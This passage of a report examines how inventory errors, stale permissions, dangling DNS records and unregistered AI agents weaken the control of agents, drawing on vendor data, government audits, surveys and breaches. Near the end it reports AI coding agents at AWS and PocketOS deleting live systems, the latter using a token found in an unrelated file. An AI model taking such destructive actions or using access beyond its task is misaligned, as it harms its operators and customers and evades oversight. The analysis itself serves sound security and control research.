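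The share of powerful identities that nobody uses is a better indicator of stale permissions. Tenable (2026) found that, on average, 49% of identities with administrator rights, or the ability to obtain them, had been idle for 90 days. Some of these should be idle, such as accounts that staff keep for emergencies, but such accounts probably don't make up half of all powerful identities.

Roles for AI services were inactive more often. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026), a blog post on the same research, reports that 73% of default roles for Amazon SageMaker, a service for building machine-learning models, were inactive, as were 70% of default roles for agents in Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. A team that tries out an agent and then abandons it can easily leave its role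 behind, because the two have to be deleted separately.

The post's most prominent comparison is harder to interpret. According to the text, 52% of non-human identities and 37% of human ones have critical excessive permissions, but the chart label describes these figures as shares of organisations. If they are shares of organisations with at least one such identity, the gap may exist only because organisations have far more non-human identities, and so more chances to give one excessive permissions. The caption also uses 37% for a different figure, the share of overprivileged non-human identities that are inactive.

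Orca Security's *2025 State of Cloud Security Report* (2025) draws on the vendor's 2025 scans of billions of assets at five cloud providers. Non-human identities outnumbered human ones by about 50 to 1. In 78% of organisations, at least one role had gone unused for 90 days, and 89% had at least one user credential unused for that long. Among AWS customers, 77% had a service account with permissions in two or more accounts, so checking only one account would miss part of what that service account could reach.

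Orca also found that its alerts about misconfigured permissions for non-human identities took an average of 337 days to close. If one such alert arrives each day, about 337 will be open at any time. A team with an excellent detection tool could still be running its agents among hundreds of known permission errors. The reconciliation arithmetic in the previous section assumed that staff correct mistakes as soon as they find them, which looks optimistic for permissions.

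Orca classes 32% of cloud assets as "neglected", meaning that they run an operating system its maker no longer supports or have gone at least 180 days without a security update. Some of these assets are also missing from inventories, since administrators don't update servers they have forgotten. But an administrator may knowingly leave a server outdated because an old application would break on a newer system, and a forgotten server that installs its own updates is not neglected by this definition.

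### Reading the percentages

Many of these results are shares of organisations that have "at least one" of something, which is more likely in larger organisations. If 1% of service accounts have too many permissions, an organisation with 265 independent accounts has a 93% chance of having at least one such account. Orca reports that 93% of organisations using Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, have at least one service account with too many permissions. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the problem affects 1% of service accounts or most of them.

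Orca's phrase "32% of cloud assets on average" could mean either the average of each company's rate or the share of all companies' assets combined, and the two can differ widely. If one company has 10 servers and neglects 5, while another has 1,000 and neglects 100, the average of their rates is 30%, but only about 10% of all the servers are neglected.

The numbers also change meaning as people repeat them, sometimes within the same company. In a year-end article, Orca Security (2025) restated its figure for neglected assets as "one third of all cloud infrastructure has simply been forgotten". The article also applied the 93% to all organisations, although it covers only those that use Kubernetes. By Orca's own count these are 70% of organisations, so the finding covers about 65% of the total. The article also misstated a figure for Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common piece of logging software.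 The original report found that 59% of organisations had at least one vulnerable asset and that 32% of the vulnerable assets were open to the internet, but the article says that 59% of the vulnerable assets were open to the internet.

Vendors' customers are not a random sample of organisations. A company that pays for cloud security software has someone who cares about security, so its accounts should be tidier than most. But some companies buy the software after a security scare, and large companies with complicated clouds need it more. It's hard to say which effect is stronger. The mix of customers can also change between editions, so an increase such as the one in management accounts doesn't necessarily mean that any organisation got worse.

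Vendor telemetry is biased because a vendor can scan only the accounts that a customer has connected. Like a cloud provider's resource list, the telemetry leaves out any account that the customer has forgotten.

### Inside one organisation's inventory

In *AI Native Asset Intelligence*, Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) at the vendor Sola Security tested a method for ranking assets by risk on a snapshot of one organisation's live systems. The snapshot shows how large a single inventory can be, with 131,625 resources of 178 types from 15 suppliers. AWS accounts for 79% of the resources and the sales software Salesforce for another 10%. The rest come from Microsoft's and Google's clouds, the code-hosting site GitHub, two login providers, a personnel system and several others.

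| Part of the inventory | Resources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and containers | 62,450 | 47.4% |
| Identity and access | 36,525 | 27.7% |
| Storage and data | 23,272 | 17.7% |
| Network | 4,587 | 3.5% |
| Source code and build systems | 2,424 | 1.8% |
| Business applications | 1,591 | 1.2% |
| Other | 775 | 0.6% |

Identity and access entries outnumber network entries by about eight to one. A team that planned an agent's containment from the network diagram alone would see only a small part of this inventory and miss most of the permissions the agent might acquire.

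An inventory must also record how its entries are connected. Engelberg and colleagues link the suppliers' records by matching identifiers such as email addresses. A language model proposes further links, which the system checks against the data. If this process misses a link, the graph will be missing an arrow. For instance, if an engineer signs in to GitHub with a personal address and to AWS with a work address, the inventory could list both accounts correctly but omit that one person controls both.

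About 30% of the resources had failed at least one security check, but the rate varied widely between suppliers. All 82 entries from Jamf, which manages Apple devices, and all 68 from the personnel system had failed a check, while none of the 1,198 from Cloudflare, a network services company, had. Such extreme results probably depend more on which checks the software runs for each supplier than on how well the organisation manages the resources. An asset with no recorded problem may never have been tested. Engelberg and colleagues allow for this by giving every asset a small minimum score.

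They also had an AI model reconsider the severity of failed checks in context, since public access is harmless for a bucket of public images but serious for one that holds customer data. Under the standard settings, 53% of the resources for which it changed a rating dropped into the lowest of five risk bands, and none of them had been there before. This suggests that raw counts of failed checks exaggerate the danger. But the experiments tested whether the scoring behaved as intended, so they don't show that the model's ratings were right.

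Only 8 of the 131,625 resources lay at the end of a route that matched one of the system's attack patterns. This share can't be compared with the much higher 2% chance per asset in the earlier illustration, because the system searched for routes through recorded links, while the illustration concerned assets missing from the record. Engelberg and colleagues observed each resource only once and had no second list to compare with the snapshot, so their study can't show how fast the inventory drifts or what it omits.

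### Abandoned addresses and domain records

Domain Name System (DNS) records are public, so outsiders can check whether they are accurate. DNS translates a name such as shop.example.com into the location of a server. When a company gives up a cloud server, it should also delete the DNS record for it. Otherwise the record becomes a "dangling record", which points to something the company no longer controls and that the cloud provider may give to another customer. The retired server in the previous section, whose address remained on an allow list, posed the same problem.

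In *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds*, Pauley, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) measured how much traffic still goes to addresses that customers have given up. Over 101 days from March 2021, they started more than three million servers in one AWS region and obtained 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of those available there. The servers received more than five million messages from cloud services, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions, locations and personal details. The senders' settings still listed these addresses as belonging to an earlier customer.

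The researchers also found 5,446 domain names that were open to takeover for the same reason, including 23 of the thousand most popular. They informed the affected organisations and identified several causes, including a lack of organisational controls and poor maintenance of services. An AI agent with an outdated address in its settings could similarly send data to a stranger without misbehaving.

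In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) looked for actual harm rather than exposure alone. In January 2020 they began monitoring about 1.5 million domain names that pointed to cloud resources and belonged to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites. The list grew to 3.1 million over three years. Some inactive names began showing near-identical maintenance pages, even though they belonged to unrelated organisations, because outsiders had taken over the resources behind them. The researchers checked such pages by hand and searched for similar ones, finding 20,904 hijacked names. A third of the hijacks lasted more than 65 days. The researchers notified more than 300 organisations, which confirmed the hijacks.

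This study illustrates the "at least one" problem. The hijacks amount to about 0.7% of the names that the researchers monitored, yet they affected 31% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. Both figures are correct, but a vendor might prefer to publish the second. The true number of hijacks is probably higher, since the method could find only those that resembled known cases. Frieß and colleagues found no takeovers of reused numerical addresses, the exposure that Pauley and colleagues had measured, because intruders preferred easier targets. The number of exposed records is therefore a poor guide to how many will cause harm.

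Earlier researchers had counted from 467 dangling records in 2016 to more than 700,000 in a later, much larger search. The counts vary partly because the studies used different methods to decide whether a resource was gone. Many sent a simple test message and treated the resource as abandoned if they got no reply. Frieß and colleagues compared three tests on one set of cloud-hosted names. A ping got an answer from 72% of them, an attempt to connect to the usual web ports from 93%, and a request for the web page from 89%. Judged by pings, 28% of the names looked dead, compared with 11% when judged by page requests. A company that reconciles its inventory with pings would likewise mark working services as retired.

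Dangling records have not become rare since then. In a study published in early 2025, the security company watchTowr tracked about 150 abandoned AWS buckets (The Record, *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*). The buckets received more than eight million requests in two months, some for software updates. Rudgers (2026) reports in *Dangling CNAMEs* that outsiders took over abandoned names at several American universities, including Berkeley and Columbia.

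The largest recent count of dangling records is in *Danglegeddon* (2026), by the security vendor Silent Push. Silent Push examined 12,527 domains of organisations that invite outsiders to report security flaws, and found 85,254 dangling records. It judged 16,544 of them worth reviewing, and its researchers took over about 4,000 names before alerting the owners. About 5,000 others were protected by the cloud provider's safeguards. Fewer than one in twenty of the records found therefore led to a demonstrated takeover. Silent Push also states that the records behind real compromises are missing from companies' configuration management databases. This is plausible, but Silent Push reports no comparison with any company's database.

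Cloud providers can make some of these errors harmless without waiting for customers to correct their records. Amazon planned changes in response to the 2022 study, and *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) presents a safer way for providers to assign addresses. In March 2026, AWS introduced a feature to prevent the reuse of deleted bucket names, which CYFIRMA's *Dead Infrastructure Hijacking* rates as the most significant structural fix so far. With protections like these, a program that relies on an outdated entry should get an error instead of reaching a stranger's server, and the error may prompt someone to correct the entry.

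## Audits and surveys of inventory accuracy

Auditors, unlike security vendors, can compare an organisation's inventory with its running systems and measure how often the two differ. Published audits cover few organisations, mostly public bodies in the United States. Surveys cover many more and include questions about AI agents, but they record what staff believe.

### Testing an inventory in both directions

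An auditor can test a server inventory by picking entries and looking for the machines they describe, or by picking running machines and looking for their entries. Auditors call the first test "book to floor" and the second "floor to book". After auditing the Senate's furniture, the Architect of the Capitol Office of Inspector General used both terms in recommending a complete count in both directions.

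Only a floor-to-book test, which starts from the running machines and checks that each has an entry, finds omissions. Suppose a company runs 500 machines and its inventory has 450 entries, of which 430 match running machines and 20 describe machines the company has scrapped. The other 70 running machines have no entry. An auditor who checks all 450 entries will find the 20 errors (4.4%) but none of the 70 omissions, while one who starts from the 500 machines will find that 14% have no entry. If the company deleted the 20 outdated entries, it would get a perfect book-to-floor score with all 70 machines still missing from the inventory.

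The floor-to-book result usually matters more for containing an agent, but book-to-floor is the right test for entries that describe a safeguard, such as a monitor.

A floor-to-book test needs a list of machines that doesn't come from the inventory. To make one, an auditor might walk through a server room, scan the network or read suppliers' bills. The test covers only the machines this search can find, and capture–recapture estimates have the same limit. The sample also has to be large enough to be likely to include unlisted machines. If 2% of machines have no entry, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of them.

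Many audits don't compare the inventory with the actual machines. In a desk review, auditors check whether each entry is complete and agrees with supporting documents. This can expose careless record-keeping, but it misses machines that have no entry, and an entry for a scrapped machine can still pass both checks.

### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory audit

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019) includes a small floor-to-book test. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs many of NASA's robotic missions, including the Mars rovers. Caltech manages JPL under contract and chooses its security controls. In December 2018, JPL's network had 26,714 computer systems, 3,511 of them servers.

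JPL's rules required an entry in its inventory database for every device that could connect to the network. A device could join the internal network only with an entry and approval from the information technology office. A separate register within the database listed applications that outsiders could reach. Staff used this register to schedule security scans and to warn administrators about new flaws, so an application missing from it might not be scanned, and its administrators might not be warned.

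The auditors chose 13 systems from sources outside the inventory: scans by the Department of Homeland Security, and reports of critical systems from Caltech, NASA and JPL's security team. They looked for each system in JPL's records and found that four did not have a proper entry in the register. When the auditors pointed this out, JPL created an entry for one system and corrected the existing information for two. It cut off outside access to the fourth, which did not meet the register's criteria. Since two of the four already had entries, at most two of the 13 systems were missing from the register entirely.

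The rate of four in 13, or 31%, can't be applied to the rest of JPL. The auditors selected the systems by judgement, partly from lists of serious vulnerabilities, so they probably picked worse cases than average. Even if the sample had been random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 61%. The sample could also have missed the hardest cases, because the Homeland Security scans covered JPL's outward-facing networks and would not have picked up a forgotten device on an internal network.

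The auditors' interviews are more informative than the error rate. To register a device, an administrator had to request a tag number, ask for the device to be imported into the database, and then link it to a security plan. Eight of the 11 administrators responsible for the sampled systems kept their own spreadsheets and periodically copied the information into the database by hand. One said that the database's update function sometimes didn't work and that he later forgot to enter the device. Someone at JPL therefore knew about many of these machines, but the information was not reliably entered in the database that the security staff used.

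### The intrusion discovered in 2018

In April 2018, JPL discovered that an intruder had taken over an external user's account and had been inside its network for about 10 months. The intruder had gained access through a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, that someone had attached to the network without approval. JPL's rules required every device on the internal network to be approved and entered in the inventory database. The inspector general presents the incident as an example of the inventory weakness but does not say outright that the database had no entry for the device.

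The intruder reached two of JPL's three main networks and took about 500 megabytes of data from 23 files. Two of the files contained export-controlled information about the Mars Science Laboratory mission.

An accurate inventory would have given staff who compared it with the network a reason to question the device. It would not have fixed JPL's gateway for outside partners, which did not confine each partner to the systems it had permission to use, or JPL's delay in repairing a known flaw on one of the four compromised systems.

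Gaps in the records also made it harder to respond. NASA's Johnson Space Center, which handles human spaceflight, disconnected from the gateway in May 2018 because officials feared for its own mission systems. While working out what was exposed, they found that Johnson had no interconnection security agreement with JPL, a document that describes a link between two organisations' systems, including a diagram and the controls on it. The officials told the auditors that an up-to-date agreement would have shown which systems and data were at risk. Johnson reconnected in November, but by March 2019 it had still not resumed using all the communications data.

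JPL added monitoring to its firewalls, moved the gateway to a properly separated part of its network and began reviewing its agreements with partners. Homeland Security scanned the whole network four months after the discovery and found no other attack paths. The inspector general also recommended that every administrator review and update the database, and that JPL's security group check periodically that they had done so. NASA accepted this recommendation and eight of the other nine. It declined the remaining one, which called for a formal programme to search for hidden intruders, because it wanted to wait for national guidance.

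### Old exceptions and unread logs at JPL

JPL's security waivers had problems similar to those of stale permissions. A waiver let an administrator skip a requirement, such as installing monthly updates, if another safeguard made up for it. In October 2018, JPL had 153 open waivers, and 54 belonged to people who had left. Nine of the 13 sampled systems had waivers that were 7 to 11 years old. Two waivers excused projects from installing an update tool that JPL no longer used. The list correctly showed that these waivers were in force, but nobody could confirm that anyone had done the required annual reviews of whether they were still needed.

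The administrators and the security team misunderstood who was monitoring the systems. Nine of the 11 administrators believed that they no longer needed to review their systems' logs once those logs went to a central tool, and eight had no access to that tool. The security team, however, regarded the administrators as the first line of defence. Several of its members also could not tell whether the central tool was receiving all the logs it should. An organisation that runs AI agents could easily make the same mistake, with two teams each recording the other as responsible for monitoring the agent.

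### Other government audits

The US Justice Department looked for systems missing from its inventory only after ransomware struck a US Marshals Service system in February 2023. The system held 15 terabytes of sensitive law-enforcement data. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026), it was outside the department's cybersecurity oversight. Leaders of the Marshals Service had let it bypass the usual rules for more than a decade, so many people must have known that it existed.

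A month later, the deputy attorney general ordered the heads of the department's more than 40 components to certify that their inventories were accurate. Ten components then added systems they had never recorded. This is good evidence that omissions were common, although the inspector general does not say how many systems were added or how thoroughly each component searched. A department official described the exercise as a one-time event.

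The inspector general's own tests started from the inventory, which listed 980 operational, unclassified systems in November 2025. Only one of the 21 operational systems that the auditors selected had a record that met every requirement, but they considered many of the deficiencies insignificant. About half of the records lacked an approved privacy document, in some cases because staff had not finished drafting or reviewing it. The auditors compared the records with paperwork rather than with the network, so this test could not have found systems missing from the inventory. They also chose the systems by judgement and warn against applying the result to the whole inventory.

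Regular checks cover only part of the inventory, which is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on it. Every quarter, components validate the systems that fall under a federal reporting law, which make up 36% of the inventory. The other 64% get no regular department-wide validation. Whether a system is checked depends on how its component categorised it, so one wrong field can exclude it from the checks that might have caught the mistake. The auditors found two such systems, and the department agreed that their categories were wrong. One component had already found 21 others when it re-examined its inventory in 2021.

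For its *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026), the Office of Inspector General at the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) exported more than 25,000 equipment records. More than 2,500 had no asset tag, the number that ties a record to a physical device, and 78% had no assigned user. A missing user is not always an error, because a server or a spare laptop may have no individual user, but some records wrongly listed people who had left.

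NARA's inventory problems began when a contractor left in 2022 without handing over complete data, and NARA had no timely process for checking what it imported. Staff have since carried out physical inventories and asked colleagues to report their devices, but the records remain incomplete. A monthly comparison of departures with returned equipment should catch items that people fail to hand back, but officials acknowledged that nobody had made this comparison in the first four months of 2025. NARA's property division keeps a second list that overlaps substantially with the first, so the agency could make a capture–recapture estimate from the lists it already has.

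Auditors at two other agencies found errors in opposite directions. MeriTalk (2026) reports on a book-to-floor problem (recorded items that could not be found) at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. The agency's records assigned more than 32,000 items to about 22,000 employees who left between April and July 2025. In November, 1,308 of the items (4%) were still listed as unreturned. The agency then located 714 of these, more than half of the apparent losses, which left 594 items, or just under 2% of the total.

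A report on unassigned equipment by the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2026) describes 677 laptops that the Federal Reserve Board kept in storage for eight months before staff added them to the inventory. An AI agent can't reach a laptop that is switched off in storage, so this omission matters less for AI control than one server missing from the inventory would. The same is true of much of the equipment in these audits. Auditors count it because it costs money and may hold sensitive data, and few of their figures cover permissions or network connections.

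### What organisations report about their AI agents

None of these audits examined a register of AI agents. Figures for agents come mainly from surveys, including the one in which 82% of respondents had found agents or automated workflows they did not know about. The original report is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). According to the accompanying press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), 418 information technology and security professionals answered online in January 2026. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Token sells software that discovers agents, and Simko (2026) uses the findings to promote it in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article on the company's website.

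Published descriptions of the 82% figure differ. According to the press release's headline, 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents reported agents they had discovered during the past year, which were therefore no longer unknown. The Cloud Security Alliance refers elsewhere to agents or workflows that "security or IT" did not previously know about, while Simko describes them as created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. An agent that an IT department built without telling the security team might count under the Alliance's description but not under Simko's.

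In the same survey, 68% of respondents said that they had high visibility of their agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least 50% of respondents (68 + 82 − 100) reported both high visibility and finding unknown agents. The Alliance and Token treat this as a sign of misplaced confidence. They may be right, especially about the 41% of respondents who had found unknown agents more than once, but organisations that search carefully also find more unknown agents.

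For example, suppose two companies each have ten unknown agents. One searches, finds eight and adds them to its register, while the other doesn't search. Only the first would count towards the survey's 82%, even though its inventory is now better, with two agents missing rather than ten. The 18% of respondents who reported no discovery may therefore include some of the organisations that know least about their agents.

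The answers about retiring agents are easier to interpret, because staff usually know whether their organisation has a procedure. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired agents they no longer needed, while 59% clearly documented each agent's purpose. Organisations seem to be better at documenting agents than at retiring them, which suggests that many agents keep permissions they no longer need.

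The often-quoted finding that 28% of organisations can reliably trace what their agents do comes from a different survey. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran it in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses. Strata Identity, which sells identity management software, sponsored the survey and helped write the questionnaire. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) gives all the answers on tracing agents and keeping a registry of them. The percentages do not add up to exactly 100.

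| Question | Fully | Partly | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you trace agents' actions to a human or system? | 28%, in all environments | 46%, in some | 9% | 16% |
| Do you keep a registry of agents? | 21%, updated in real time | 32%, not in real time | 40%, most of whom plan one within a year | 9% |

Tracing an agent's actions depends on the inventory as well as on logs, because investigators need a record of which agent was using a service account. In the survey, 45% of respondents had tools that follow an agent's session from end to end, but only 28% could trace actions everywhere, so some of those tools presumably cover only part of the organisation's systems.

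Many respondents relied on human oversight to make up for poor visibility, and 68% rated it essential or very important. The Alliance considers this rational but hard to scale. Human oversight works only for agents that someone has connected to the approval process.

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 54% reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. In another Alliance survey, conducted in January 2026, more than two-thirds of 228 professionals could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Zenity and Aembit, which commissioned these surveys, sell security products for agents.

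The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. In the Token survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 47% in the Zenity survey, which the Alliance published within the same week. Differences in wording or who answered could easily explain the gap. The sampling error on the 82% would be only about four percentage points if the 418 respondents were a random sample, but people who choose to answer a survey on agent security probably think about the subject more than most.

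### Comparing the audits with the surveys

Audits are stronger evidence than surveys about the organisations they cover. The auditors at JPL identified four systems with faulty records, which officials then corrected. A survey respondent at JPL in 2017 could have reported in good faith that every device on the internal network needed an inventory entry and an approval, while an intruder was using an unapproved device. Respondents can't report omissions they haven't discovered, so survey figures on unknown agents cover only past omissions.

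But inspectors general don't choose their subjects at random. The National Archives evaluation, for example, began because recent staff departures had raised the risk of lost equipment. Government agencies also differ from private companies. They have legal duties to keep inventories, which should improve their records, but they run old systems and divide responsibility among many offices. Surveys reach private companies of many sizes and can cover agents years before audits do.

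Audits and surveys agree most clearly that organisations track departures and removals poorly. JPL kept waivers for people who had left, and the National Archives failed to compare departures with returned equipment. Few survey respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Organisations have more incentive to record a new laptop or agent, because somebody needs it to work, than to record its removal, which nobody is waiting for.

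The audits and surveys also show that an organisation's inventory is often spread over several lists. At JPL, many administrators had their own spreadsheets. In the Strata survey, respondents kept their agent registries in standalone databases (60%), identity providers (42%), internal service registries (34%) and outside platforms (17%), with some using more than one. A team could reduce its omissions considerably by combining its existing lists, although that won't reveal a device that is on none of them.

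Neither kind of evidence gives a general rate at which inventories omit agents. An auditor could measure one with a floor-to-book test, which would start from a random sample of recent actions in a database's own logs, such as 100 deletions by service accounts. The auditor would then ask the organisation to identify the agent or program behind each action, its entry in the register and the person responsible. The share that staff could not explain would be a much better guide to that database's error rate than their confidence.

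## Breaches and outages caused by forgotten systems and permissions

The auditors found many inventory errors but could link few of them to harm. Five other cases show how a mistaken belief about a system or an access right can lead to a breach or an outage. At Equifax, Cloudflare and Microsoft, an outside intruder exploited something the organisation had overlooked, as had happened at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. At Amazon and at PocketOS, a small software company, there was no intruder, and an AI agent that the company itself was running reportedly caused the damage.

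Most of what is known about these cases comes from the affected organisations, which have the logs and the staff who were there but also have an incentive to protect their reputations.

### Equifax, 2017

Equifax is one of the three main companies that compile credit reports on American consumers. In March 2017, the government warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, common software for building websites. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how Equifax handled the warning. The company sent it to its administrators and scanned its network a week later. The scan missed the flaw on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports, so Equifax had no reason to think the site needed fixing.

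The site was still running the flawed software. The warning went to an outdated mailing list, so the people responsible for installing the fix there never received it. The scan could have caught the problem anyway, but it also missed the site.

The flaw stayed in place for more than four months, and intruders had access from May until late July. They went unnoticed partly because a device Equifax relied on to inspect encrypted traffic had stopped inspecting it when the device's digital certificate expired. SecureWorld, a security news site, quotes GAO as saying the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach, while congressional investigators gave figures of 8 and 19 months. After staff renewed the certificate, inspection resumed and an administrator noticed commands that were not part of normal operations.

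The intruders at Equifax accessed personal information on at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly a million elsewhere. The US tax agency ended one of its contracts with the company.

Equifax's investigation named four main factors: failure to identify the flawed system, failure to detect the intruders, lack of separation between databases, and poor data governance. The company reported steps to address all four, but GAO did not independently check them. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) announced the results of a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff, who called the breach "entirely preventable". That seems fair, although an accurate inventory was only one way to prevent it. If Equifax had kept its databases separate, it could have lost far less data even after overlooking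 the same website.

### Cloudflare, 2023

On 18 October 2023, Cloudflare traced an attack on its systems to a theft at Okta, which provided its staff login service. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the security team had contained the attack and that no customer information or systems were affected. Cloudflare planned to replace all of the thousands of its credentials exposed in the theft.

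Three Cloudflare executives, Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, write in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff left four credentials unchanged, one token and those of three service accounts, because they mistakenly believed that nothing was using them. The token gave remote access to the system that held Cloudflare's internal wiki and its database of bugs and tasks. One of the accounts had administrator rights over that database, and another had access to the company's source code. The third gave access to a separate cloud environment with no customer or sensitive data.

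TechTarget said it was unclear why anyone had thought the credentials were unused. Cloudflare had presumably recorded them somewhere, since staff had a view on whether they were in use. If so, the inventory listed the credentials but gave them the wrong status, as with the database labelled "safe to remove" in the earlier example.

Even if these credentials had been unused, that would have been a poor reason to leave them alone. An unused credential works just as well for a thief, and deleting it disrupts nothing. If someone deletes a credential that is still in use, a program will fail, alerting staff to the mistake.

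The four credentials remained valid for about five weeks after the first attack. An intruder started testing them on 14 November and got into the wiki and the bug database the next day. Cloudflare's logs recorded this, but the security team received no alert until 23 November, two minutes after the intruder added one of the service accounts to an administrator group. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert and had cut off the intruder completely by the next day.

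The harm was limited. The intruder opened 202 of the wiki's 194,100 pages and 36 of more than two million tickets, including some about Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft. Cloudflare also treated 76 of its 11,904 code repositories as stolen, although it could not confirm that they were. It found no evidence that the intruder had reached customer databases or its global network. The intruder's attempts to get into a server in a new data centre in São Paulo also failed, even though an access rule for that server was not in force.

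Cloudflare's response to the four omissions occupied a large part of its technical staff for more than a month. The company replaced every credential for its live systems, more than 5,000, and examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion. It physically separated its test systems, wiped and reinstalled every machine in its global network, and searched for unused accounts and for passwords left in tickets or code. It also replaced the equipment in São Paulo, although the manufacturers had found nothing wrong with it. The four omissions were well below 1% of the thousands of credentials, an error rate that would probably have passed most audits.

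### Microsoft, 2023–24

Microsoft divides its cloud into tenants, each with its own directory of users. One was an old test tenant that had no role in running live services. By late 2023, company policy required multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) states that a team setting up the same tenant in 2024 would have had this protection automatically.

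The old tenant still contained an account without multifactor authentication. An old test application also had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, so an attacker could get from a neglected test account to the email of senior executives. Anyone who saw the word "test" in an inventory would be unlikely to look for such a route. Microsoft hasn't published what its records contained about the account or the application. The inventory may have omitted them, or it may have listed them correctly while nobody thought about what they could reach.

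Microsoft has not said how long the application had kept its access. An intruder, which the US and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, started using the route in late November 2023. Microsoft detected the intrusion six to seven weeks later, on 12 January (Microsoft, 2024). Investigators identified the intrusion by reviewing activity logs from the company's email service.

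The intruder took messages and documents from a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and legal and cybersecurity staff. Microsoft first said it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed source code or customer systems. By March, the company said the intruder had accessed source code and internal systems and was trying to use stolen secrets against Microsoft's customers, according to TechTarget.

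Some of the emails stolen through Microsoft's forgotten test access were correspondence with US federal agencies, and some contained credentials. CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* (2024) called this "a grave and unacceptable risk" and required agencies to work out what the emails contained, reset any exposed credentials, and deactivate associated applications that they no longer used.

Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to its old systems immediately, even where this would disrupt its business. Its September 2024 progress report, *Securing our future*, says that the company had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants. It had also introduced a system that gives new test tenants secure settings and a strict limit on how long they can exist. That limit may matter more in the long run than the clean-up, because nobody has to remember to delete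 a test tenant.

*Securing our future* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that 1.4 million unused applications had been removed by July 2026. It advises customers to inventory every tenant and check for drift, and concludes that security foundations last only if organisations test them continuously.

### The AWS outage, December 2025

Engineers at AWS reportedly let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025, which caused an outage. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*. In a public response, Amazon blamed the outage on a "misconfigured role".

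Amazon has not disclosed how long the role had been misconfigured. The role may have had too many permissions from the start, or it may have kept stale permissions from earlier work. Amazon also has not said how staff discovered the problem, though the outage presumably alerted them.

The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It lasted 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Reuters. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The company has since added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

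Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about the cause. The newspaper, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". One of its sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

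Amazon attributed the event to user error and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It argued that the same error could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change, and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It also denied the Financial Times's report of a second AWS outage. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* describes the underlying question as who or what is responsible when something goes wrong.

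The two accounts are compatible. The role gave the agent permission to delete the environment, and the agent reportedly chose to do so to fix a problem. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same. But that doesn't mean a person would have been as likely to, and an engineer might well have hesitated before deleting something customers were using.

If Amazon's explanation is correct, the outage counts as an inventory error, because engineers who knew how much the role allowed would presumably have restricted it. Peer review makes sense under either account, because a second engineer may notice that a role is too broad or question a plan to delete a live system.

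### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and relied on Railway's backups. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created a Railway token to add and remove web addresses, and had no idea that it could do anything else.

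The token could do anything that Railway's programming interface allowed, including deleting live data. Railway kept backups in the same storage volume as the original data, so deleting the volume would delete both. PocketOS's most recent recoverable backup was three months old.

AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, an entry in a public catalogue of harm involving AI, dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. According to Crane, the agent had a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, using the token, which it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

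Crane does not say how old the token was. He learned what it could do only when the data was lost, and within ten minutes he had publicly contacted Railway's chief executive. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

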